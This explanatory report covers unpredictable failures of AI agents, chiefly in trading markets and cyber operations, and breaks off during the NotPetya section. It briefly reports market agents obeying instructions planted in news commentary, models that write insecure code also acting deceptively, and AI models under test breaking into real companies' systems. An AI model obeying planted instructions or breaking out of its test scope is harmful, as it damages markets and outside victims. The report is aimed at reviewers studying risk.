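# Unpredictable failures of advanced AI in finance, cyber operations, biology and military decisions

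## What makes a failure unpredictable

An AI system's failure is unpredictable if the people responsible did not foresee its kind, size or path when they approved the system. Such failures matter most where mistakes spread fast or cannot be undone, as in finance, cyber operations (the attack and defence of computer networks), biology and military decisions. Organisations in these fields use or test AI *agents*, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a trading account or a code terminal. A reviewer approves or rejects a *deployment*, meaning one AI system in use in one setting, with its permissions, data, users and connections. Two deployments that each work as intended can still do harm together, which is one reason checking each separately is not enough. Sociologists and engineers studied the same difficulty in reactors, aircraft and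 chemical plants long before modern AI, and many of the ideas a reviewer needs come from their work.

### Three kinds of surprise

A *failure mode* is a particular way a system can go wrong. A car's battery can go flat, a tyre can burst, or the brakes can wear out. Drivers know about these failures and plan for them, but they can still be surprised in three ways.

Sometimes nobody has thought of the failure mode. For example, the owner of a new robot vacuum cleaner sets it to run at night, a puppy soils the carpet, and the machine spreads the mess through every room. Sometimes people know the kind of failure but misjudge its size. A family whose cellar takes in a little water each spring keeps its boxes on a low shelf, and one year the water reaches the ceiling. And sometimes a person predicts the failure but the decision-maker ignores the warning. A mechanic tells a driver that the brake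 pads are nearly gone, the driver puts off the repair, and the brakes fail on a hill.

These kinds of failure need different remedies. A wider search that includes people from outside the project can turn up failure modes the designers never imagined. It does little for the family with the wet cellar, who had already considered flooding but needed to ask how bad the worst year could be. They needed to consider *tail risk*, the risk from rare outcomes that are far worse than the usual ones. Where decision-makers have ignored a warning, more analysis doesn't help, and someone with the authority to stop the deployment has to act on the warning.

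New facts can change how an accident is classified. In 2011 the abstract of sociologist Charles Perrow's essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant as unpredictable. In November 2012 the plant's operator, TEPCO, admitted that it had chosen to ignore warnings of the earthquake and tsunami dangers. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) therefore classed Fukushima as a preventable failure of management. It classed the 2008 financial crisis the same way, because bank risk assessors, government agencies and well-known investors had warned of it for years.

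Hindsight, however, can also make a failure look more predictable than it was, and a reviewer should allow for this. *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that US safety inspectors passed shortly after a gas leak at the company's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in December 1984. Nine months later, a similar leak at the West Virginia plant put about 135 people in hospital. The inspectors returned and this time found "an accident waiting to happen". Evidence that people foresaw a failure is much stronger if it dates from before the event.

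### Risk, uncertainty and unknown unknowns

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk from uncertainty. *Risk* has known odds. A gambler can calculate them for dice, and a fire insurer can estimate them by counting how many houses of a given type burn each year. Under *uncertainty*, people can name a possible outcome, such as a war between two particular countries within five years, but have no set of similar cases from which to estimate its odds. A bank faces risk when a fraud filter it has used for years wrongly blocks some card payments, because it can estimate the error rate from millions of past payments. It faces uncertainty when its trading agent goes through a market panic for the first time. Staff may still put a probability on the agent failing, but they have to rely on judgement because they have no record of how it behaves in a panic.

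*Unknown unknowns*, a phrase that US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made famous in 2002, are outcomes missing from the list of possibilities, so nobody can give them even a rough probability. A safety analyst who adds up the probabilities of all the listed accident paths therefore underestimates the total probability of an accident by whatever the unlisted paths contribute.

Nuclear engineers have used such calculations for decades. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima* (2011), severe reactor accidents have happened much more often than the risk models predicted. The comparison rests on a handful of accidents, but the article also identifies a mechanism: the models do badly when a single event disables several safety systems. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in every thousand times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together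 once in a million times. But if a flood would disable both, the probability of losing both is at least the probability of that flood.

Regulators also have trouble with failures that nobody has listed. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that this wording largely leaves out harms that cascade unpredictably through connected systems.

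### Where the unpredictability comes from

Surprises in an AI deployment have three main sources: the model's behaviour in conditions that nobody tested, the setting, and interaction with other systems.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model's loss is much easier to forecast than its ability to do a particular task. Loss falls so smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that they can estimate the improvement before paying for it. But versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion managed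 8% and the one with 175 billion reached 80%. The researchers compare this with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than any single day. Because one task is a tiny part of what a model does, performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes gradually.

Part of such a jump can come from the scoring, as when a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently of the others. Scores of 0.8%, 8% and 80% for the whole answer then correspond to about 20%, 43% and 93% for each digit, which is a much gentler climb. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument. Testers who track partial success may therefore anticipate the jump. But many real harms also require every step to work, so the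 jump in the overall score can be what matters.

Users can also find abilities that the developer never meant to offer. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but the game still had the model's full range of abilities. Ganguli and colleagues recount that players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

Later models have continued to gain abilities abruptly, and developers found that this can also happen when a model does more computation before answering, with no increase in its size. OpenAI's o3, which works this way, solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had reached 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to stay too hard for AI for at least several years. A reviewer who tests a model with one amount of computation may therefore learn little about what it can do with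 more. Kolt and colleagues also report that faults spread from one subject to others: models that produce insecure code tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in matters unrelated to code.

The setting can cause a failure even when the model has not changed since testing. Engineers call a systematic difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use *distributional shift*. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) illustrates it with constructed scenarios. In one, a company trains its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a human face near the windscreen, and engineers confirm on a test track that this works. Then city buses carry a singer's face to promote a concert tour, and taxis across the country brake hard beside them, causing thousands of collisions. In another, navigation apps send drivers from a blocked motorway onto side roads that are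 clear because the residents have fled a wildfire. A setting may also lack a barrier that everyone assumes is there, as in 2026, when AI models under test broke into real companies' systems.

Interaction between systems is the hardest source of unpredictable failure to test for, because the fault need not lie in any one deployment. In another of Arnold and Toner's hypothetical cases, an engineer at a regional electricity grid accidentally puts simulated figures into a public data feed for a few seconds. A power company's software treats them as a huge oversupply and shuts down several plants, causing a regional blackout.

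Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish four levels at which such trouble can become systemic. Many organisations may rely on one model, so that its errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Several models may fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. A model may sit inside a large online platform whose recommendations feed back into what users do, or inside an institution, such as a court or bank, that turns its errors into policy. The single model in the first case is an example of a *shared dependency*, which is a model, supplier, data feed or piece of software on which many deployments rely. A *correlated failure* occurs when systems fail together because they share a cause or respond alike. Hacker and colleagues criticise the AI Act for presuming systemic risk mainly from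 the amount of computation used to train a model, since a small model deep inside critical infrastructure may do more damage than a large one with few connections.

### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

Perrow's theory of *normal accidents* explains why some interactions are so hard to guard against. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The book begins with an everyday example. A coffee pot cracks on the morning of an important appointment, and in the rush that follows you lock your keys inside. The neighbour's car won't start. A strike has stopped the buses, so there are no free taxis either. Each mishap is trivial, but the strike removes both the bus and the taxi as fallbacks.

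Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* sets out the two dimensions the theory uses to classify systems, interactions and coupling. Interactions can be linear or complex. An assembly line has linear interactions, because a breakdown affects the next station in ways that anyone can follow. Interactions are complex in a chemical plant that pipes waste heat from one stage back to an earlier one, because a fault can reappear where nobody is looking for it. Coupling is *tight* when the link between parts is so fast or rigid that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A dam has tight coupling and linear interactions, so people understand the failure but cannot stop it. In a university, interactions are complex but coupling is loose, so a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher while the dean resolves the problem.

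The danger comes from complexity and tight coupling together. Designers add backups and alarms against single failures, but they cannot prepare for every combination of two or three small failures. When one occurs, complexity keeps the operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to work it out. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one alone. But the instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators made matters worse by following their training, and over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it results from the nature of the system, even though it may be very rare.

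Perrow also doubted that one organisation could provide both the central command that tightly coupled systems need and the local discretion that complex systems need. Tight coupling leaves no time to confer, and only those at the top can see the whole system. But when small faults combine in odd ways, only the people on the spot can make sense of them.

Perrow acknowledged limits to his claim. Most accidents come from the failure of a single component, and better care could prevent them. He attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes. Not every failure cascades. When computers' two-digit dates rolled over at the start of 2000, many small systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was more loosely coupled than many people, including him, had thought.

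A group at Berkeley replied by studying US Navy carriers, air traffic control and the managers of a Californian power grid, all of which performed complex and dangerous tasks every day almost without error. *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) nevertheless accepted that accidents in such systems are to be expected. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists what the researchers saw. Staff trained continuously, crew members watched each other's work, and warnings travelled by several channels; a nuclear-powered carrier had twenty different communication devices. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. The psychologist Karl Weick, an early member of the group, described a frame of mind in which people dwell on small failures and distrust simple explanations.

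These habits also resolve the manager's dilemma. In the group's view, as Haavik (2021) describes it in *Debates and politics in safety science*, leaders set the premises for decisions centrally and then let people make the decisions locally.

Perrow maintained that normal accidents follow from the characteristics of the system and happen whether or not the organisation has high-reliability practices. This is how Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), who had tried to reconcile the two theories, summarise his answer. In 2011 he granted that design, training and mindfulness can always do more, but held that some systems are still too dangerous to exist. He also relied on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal and found the high-reliability account inadequate.

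That record can support either side, because the near misses may show how lucky the United States has been or how well its defences work, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They criticise both camps for labelling whole industries as tightly coupled without examining the designs. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers deliberately loosened its coupling. They divided the sky into separate sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from their accident records, which would make the argument circular. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* discusses a further weakness, that no accident-free record can rule out a normal accident in the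 future.

The theory therefore predicts poorly how often an industry will have accidents, but it is useful for deciding where to look inside a particular design. Coupling is partly a choice, and loosening it usually makes the system somewhat less efficient. The high-reliability findings show that skilled people can manage a great deal of complexity, but Roberts notes that the researchers picked the organisations for their success. The organisations also took many years to reach that standard, Roberts notes, and a new AI deployment has no such history.

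### The order of work

A reviewer first writes down how the deployment will actually run: what the system may do, what data it reads, who uses it and what it connects to. The reviewer then lists plausible ways it could cause harm in the field concerned, noting who has already warned about each and how large they thought the harm could be. The next step is to trace the links to other deployments, marking those too fast for a person to interrupt and any supplier or model that many deployments share. In the flash crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, which shows how little time a person may have to intervene. The reviewer can then estimate what testing has missed, keeping measured odds separate from judgement. No search will find every failure mode, so the reviewer also needs limits that work whatever the cause, such as a *circuit breaker*, a preset rule that halts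 activity when it crosses a measured threshold. The last step is to decide how much caution the remaining ignorance justifies, which may mean waiting, approving a smaller deployment or refusing.

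## Finding joint failures among trading and banking systems

A trading firm usually tests a new system by replaying old market data and calculating the profit the system's trades would have made. But the recorded prices and traders do not respond to those trades, so the test cannot show what happens when hundreds of similar systems sell together. To find that kind of failure, a reviewer simulates a market in which orders move the price, adds many copies of the system, and gives them all the same news.

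AI agents already trade with real money. Robinhood, a US broker for private investors, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Builders tend to copy a few published designs that share models and news feeds, so one false report can reach many agents at once. In mid-2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

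No such meltdown has happened yet, so reviewers have to learn from older automated systems and from simulations. Two accidents, in 2010 and 2012, help distinguish the faults a firm can find alone from those it can find only with a model of the whole market.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the main US share indexes fell more than 5% in five minutes and recovered almost completely in the next few. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The trouble started in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors who own shares often sell these contracts to protect themselves against a fall in share prices.

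At 2:32 p.m., with prices already volatile and buy orders thinning out, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If that volume rose from 20,000 contracts to 100,000, the program's target would rise from 1,800 to 9,000, even if most of the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts among themselves.

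High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the first sales, but they and the other short-term intermediaries could take on little more. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade over four days and found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, a routine way to profit from a price gap. Their trades spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

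By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, under 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price of the E-mini steadied and began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Private investors' *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level, now reached a market with few buyers. Some of the remaining offers were *stub quotes*, such as a bid of one cent, which market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, told the US Senate that 326 securities had fallen more than 60% and exchanges had cancelled over 20,000 trades. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

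Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern while prices fell, so monitoring those firms for unusual behaviour would have revealed little. Researchers still disagree about how much the fund's program contributed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that none of the program's orders would trade immediately when submitted, but a later study found that half would. Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, attributed the crash to several factors interacting across the two markets.

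The fund could have found part of the problem itself by reading the program's design, noticing that it had no price limit, and asking what it would do in a falling market. Replaying an ordinary day would not have revealed the problem, because the program would have sold its 9% as designed. How the selling then spread from futures to shares and led to one-cent trades depended on other firms' spare capacity and on thousands of private investors' orders. No single firm had that information, and even the regulators' staff needed months to assemble it.

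### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares, broke that rule and lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the cause of the loss to 2003.

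Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg did this too, and a counter stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

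In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at private investors. The code was meant to replace an old feature called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated that feature. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg there as well. In 45 minutes, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, buying $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and selling $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight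 accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight's own checks could have caught this at several points. The SEC's order says that a second technician might have noticed the missing server, and that a retest in 2005 might have revealed the missing counter. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

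Each change was harmless without the others, so Knight's loss was a small joint failure within one company. Knight had all the components and could have tested them together. Instead, its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. An automatic spending limit would have contained the loss whatever the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to SMARS.

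Checks of this kind are still necessary for AI agents, which also run on servers and reuse old code. But these checks do not show how other firms' agents will respond to the same event. To predict that, a reviewer needs to know how much different models behave alike.

### Measuring how alike the models are

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. The researchers asked each model about each scenario five times and averaged its answers.

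They then used a regression to estimate how much of each model's trading was explained by the gap between a share's price and its value. Buying a share for $100 when it is worth $120, for example, helps to correct the price. Here, "error" means the rest of each trade, which can include sensible reactions to a trend or an analyst's view as well as mistakes.

If the models' errors were independent, one model's excessive buying would tend to cancel another's excessive selling. Suppose instead that each model's error has variance s, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, and that any two models' errors have an average correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors have no linear relation, and 1 means that they move in step. For N models, the variance of the average error is

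(1 − r)s/N + rs

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the independent parts of the errors cancel. The second term does not contain N, so adding models never reduces it. Ross and colleagues measured s at 0.021 and rs at 0.010, which makes r about 0.48. With 100 models, the first term is 0.011/100, or 0.00011, and the total is about 0.0101. If the errors were independent, the total would be 0.021/100, or about 0.0002. So 100 of these models cancel one another's errors about as well as two independent models would.

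The formula is ordinary statistics, so the experiment's contribution is the measured value of r. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a study of prediction markets, in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. Ross and colleagues found that sharing a developer did not significantly predict how similar two models' errors were, but that more capable pairs made significantly more similar errors. The finding about capability is only suggestive, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models and one unusual model would affect six pairs.

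The researchers next put agents into a simulated market for a single share. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the session and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Each run used copies of one model alongside *noise traders*, simulated participants who buy and sell at random. As the proportion of agents rose, the price stayed closer to the true value. The agents bought when the share was cheap and sold when it was expensive. The model that did so most aggressively kept the average gap between price and true value smallest, at about $1.33.

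A second set of runs gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the comments were generic and mixed, the agents still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders alone did, though short-term price swings grew with the number of agents. In the other condition, all eight comments contained a false claim that the stated value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to use a lower figure. The price then strayed further from the true value as the number of agents grew. In a market with only agents, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

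The false comments included an instruction, so the second result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions in their news feed. This weakness is still realistic because outsiders write much of what a trading agent reads. The simulation did not vary the number of agents or mix models, so it did not test the formula's prediction that adding more agents leaves the risk in place. Wang and Saxena's experiment varied both the number of agents and the mix of models.

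### From one headline to a crash

Wang and Saxena first recorded how three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) manage a holding of 300 shares. They showed each model 108 market situations three times. Half of the situations included an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all the shares.

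The models also saw reconstructions of four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold on a fake press release that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. They differed on a tweet sent from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases, whereas Luna almost always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the tweet referred to "the President" but in only 28% when it named Barack Obama, apparently because it recognised the original hoax. Testing an agent on famous cases can therefore make it look more sceptical than it is.

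The researchers then filled a simulated market with agents that followed these recorded decisions. Each traded once every four minutes, roughly the time a popular published design takes to reach a decision. *Value traders*, who buy when the price is below the true value, provided the demand. After the fake headline, a group of 100 DeepSeek agents pushed the price down by at least 5% in only 2% of runs. A group of 150 did so in 30% of runs, and a group of 200 in 92%. With 300 agents, the price fell that far in every run, whichever model the agents used.

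The same agents would have passed a test that included only a few of them. The market crashed when they sold faster than the value traders could buy. When Luna made the decisions live, based on prices that its own sales had moved, 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, the same rate as with the recorded decisions.

DeepSeek agents also caused crashes without a hoax. The researchers simulated a large investor's sale that lowered the price by 2.6% without agents. DeepSeek agents tend to sell when their holdings have lost money, and adding 300 of them turned the sale into a crash in 94% of runs. Luna agents ignored price changes and had no effect. A larger sale, modelled on one in 2010, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

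US exchanges have a mechanism called Limit Up-Limit Down, which is meant to pause trading in large stocks when prices move suddenly. It prevents trades more than 5% away from the average price of the previous five minutes, and trading stops if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. In the simulation, the pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. If a share drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, for example, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, just below the current price. In the 2010-sized crash, the pause started about twice per run, but the price still fell by 12.9%.

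The researchers also tested three controls that work outside the language model. An *order freeze* blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. *Hard limits* cap each agent's holding and stop it trading once it has lost 3%. A *second-source rule* keeps agents from acting on a headline until another source confirms it. The table gives Wang and Saxena's figures for the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

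| Control | Fake headline | Moderate sale | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents present | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second-source rule stopped all the damage from the headline but did nothing when agents reacted to prices. It would also fail if a second outlet copied the first. When the rule covered only half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The order freeze worked against all three shocks because it responded to falling prices, whatever the cause. But it also triggered in calm markets, on average 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour with 400 Gemini agents.

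When the researchers replaced the hard limits with stop-loss orders, a familiar safeguard here set to sell at a 3% loss, the price more than halved in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past the 3% threshold, which set off further sales. It was much safer in this market for an agent to stop trading and keep its shares, though a firm testing one agent would probably consider a stop-loss prudent.

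These results depend on the design of the simulated market, which behaved like the market for a thinly traded stock. With twice as many value traders, the headline never caused a crash with 200 agents, but it still did every time with 400. When each agent traded on its own schedule of between one and ten minutes, the market crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% with 600. Mixing the three models barely reduced crashes after the headline, because all three sold. The number of agents needed for a crash is therefore uncertain, but a threshold appeared in every variation.

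### Evidence that agents herd less than people

*Herding* means many market participants making the same trade at the same time, and some evidence suggests that AI could reduce it. In a classic experiment, each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see how earlier participants traded. A *cascade* occurs when people ignore their own hints and follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), of the US Federal Reserve, used language models to repeat an experiment of this kind that was first run with finance professionals.

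The models followed their own hints 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. No experiment has yet tested whether herding among agents grows under market stress, according to the same paper.

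This finding is compatible with the simulated crashes because the experiment measured copying, whereas Wang and Saxena's agents all read the same headline and each decided independently to sell. A trader who relies on private information can counteract herding as long as that information differs from everyone else's. A reviewer should therefore test separately how an agent reacts to other traders and how it reacts to news that many others will also receive.

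In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) looked for price bubbles that arise without false news. They recreated a laboratory market in which six participants forecast an asset's price over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its true value is 3/0.05, or 60. The price in each period is the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, and if everyone forecasts 80, the price is about 79, so a shared forecast nearly comes true.

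Human groups produced bubbles in five of six sessions. Ten of the 15 language models, each tested in groups of six copies, never produced one. Three of those ten, including Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, kept the price at or very near 60. Four models produced a bubble every time, and a fifth did so in 40% of runs. The models that formed bubbles were generally mid-ability models that could extrapolate a trend but not calculate the true value.

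Markets can still form bubbles when they include more capable models. The researchers built a market from six different models, only two of which had formed bubbles on their own, and it produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs. Some of the bubbles began after 25 quiet periods. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini also changed their behaviour when each traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a bubble-forming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both first forecast a price of 60, earned less than they could have, and then switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash earned more than the Qwen agents by predicting their forecasts, and it made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini earned less than the Qwen agents and made the swings smaller.

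A laboratory market with six forecasters differs greatly from a stock exchange, where investors can bet against a bubble. The result still gives reviewers a reason to test an agent alongside different and less capable ones. Testing Gemini-3-Flash only with copies of itself would have been misleading, because it looked perfectly stable among them.

### Faster deposit runs

Bank runs are a related danger. A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If customers believe that others are about to withdraw, each has a reason to withdraw first, and even a sound bank can fail. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day. Michael Barr, a former vice chair for supervision at the Federal Reserve, suggested in November 2026 that AI agents could make such runs faster.

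Many customers are slow to react to news about their bank because they do not follow it and moving an account takes effort. An agent that manages a household's or company's cash can check the news every few minutes and transfer money at night or at weekends. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits, a quarter of them managed by agents, and can raise $20 billion in cash within a day. If every agent sensibly protects its own customer by withdrawing the money after the same rumour, together they will ask for $25 billion, possibly before the bank's managers have met.

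Agents could also make runs less likely. The US government generally insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, and an agent could recognise that its customer's money is insured and leave it there. It could also divide a larger sum among several banks in advance, so that the customer has no reason to withdraw it in a panic.

Which effect is larger depends on the agents' instructions and on how they treat rumours. The hoax tests are a reason for concern because models reading the same tweet differed greatly in whether they waited for confirmation. A bank or software company reviewing a cash-management agent can run a similar test by giving many copies a false report about a named bank, counting how many withdraw and how quickly, and comparing the total withdrawn with the cash that bank could raise in that time. The test should include a payment outage, since agents could mistake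 a cyberattack that disrupted several banks at once for the start of a run.

### What one firm can see

A reviewer at one firm cannot know how many competitors use the same model, and so cannot calculate the probability of a joint failure. The reviewer can more practically find the number of agents at which a simulated market crashes, then judge whether that number is plausible. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, this threshold rose roughly in line with the market's capacity to absorb sales. A market five times deeper crashed in every run with 1,500 agents, which is about 1% of the agentic accounts that Robinhood reported. That many agents could plausibly trade one stock on the same headline.

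The results of joint tests can become outdated even if the firm changes nothing. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that vendors update the models they host, so the version a firm approved may not be the one now trading. An update to a widely used model would also change many firms' agents at once. Firms therefore need to record which version made each decision and repeat the joint tests when the version changes.

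A reviewer also needs to inspect the running code. Wang and Saxena examined seven published trading agents with public code and found that none enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. One of them, QuantAgent, lacked the risk-control agent and the stop-loss described in its paper. Brokers in the United States and trading firms in the European Union must already have automatic order checks, so an agent that trades through them will face some limits. But those limits apply to each customer or firm separately, so a thousand small accounts can all sell at once without any of them exceeding its limit.

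Supervisors are better placed to look across firms, but their rules do not yet fully cover AI. In April 2026 US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on managing model risk, and Ren and colleagues note that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. Ross and colleagues propose that supervisors test populations of models together, much as they already monitor risks that build up across banks. To do that, a supervisor would have to find out from each firm which model and version its agents use, which news feeds they read, and how much they can sell in a few minutes.

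## Finding how cyber tests, attacks and defences reach unintended victims

Every cyber operation has a *scope*, the set of systems that the people running it mean to affect. For an attacker, the scope is an enemy's computers; for a security company, its customers' computers; and for a tester, an isolated practice target. But software runs on any suitable machine it reaches, including machines outside the scope. A reviewer therefore checks which outside systems the software could reach through networks, suppliers and automatic updates, and whom it could harm there.

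Software distribution channels deserve the closest scrutiny because computers tend to accept whatever arrives through them. These channels played a part in the 2017 NotPetya attack, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and two of the 2026 incidents in which AI models under test broke into real companies.

### An attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide

On 27 June 2017, officers of Russia's military intelligence agency released NotPetya, a program that scrambled the data on Windows computers beyond recovery. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data. The officers had broken into the systems of the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and sent the malware to M.E.Doc users disguised as an update.

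Foreign companies with an office in Ukraine used M.E.Doc too. NotPetya could copy itself from one infected computer across a company's internal network with no further instructions. It used a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to exploit a Windows flaw, and it collected passwords as it spread. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw three months earlier, but NotPetya could use passwords from a single unpatched computer to get into others that were fully up to date.

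*The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), by the journalist Andy Greenberg, describes how the malware hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, where a finance executive had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed on one computer in Odesa. The infection disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, and lorries queued outside a terminal in New Jersey. About 150 of Maersk's servers each held a copy of the records of who could use its network. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. The copies would have protected Maersk if the servers had failed independently, but the same malware could reach every server that was connected to the network.

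In 2016, some of Maersk's IT managers warned that malware in one part of the company's network could spread to the rest. The company approved money for a redesign, but according to Greenberg, senior managers' bonuses did not depend on the work, and it never went ahead.

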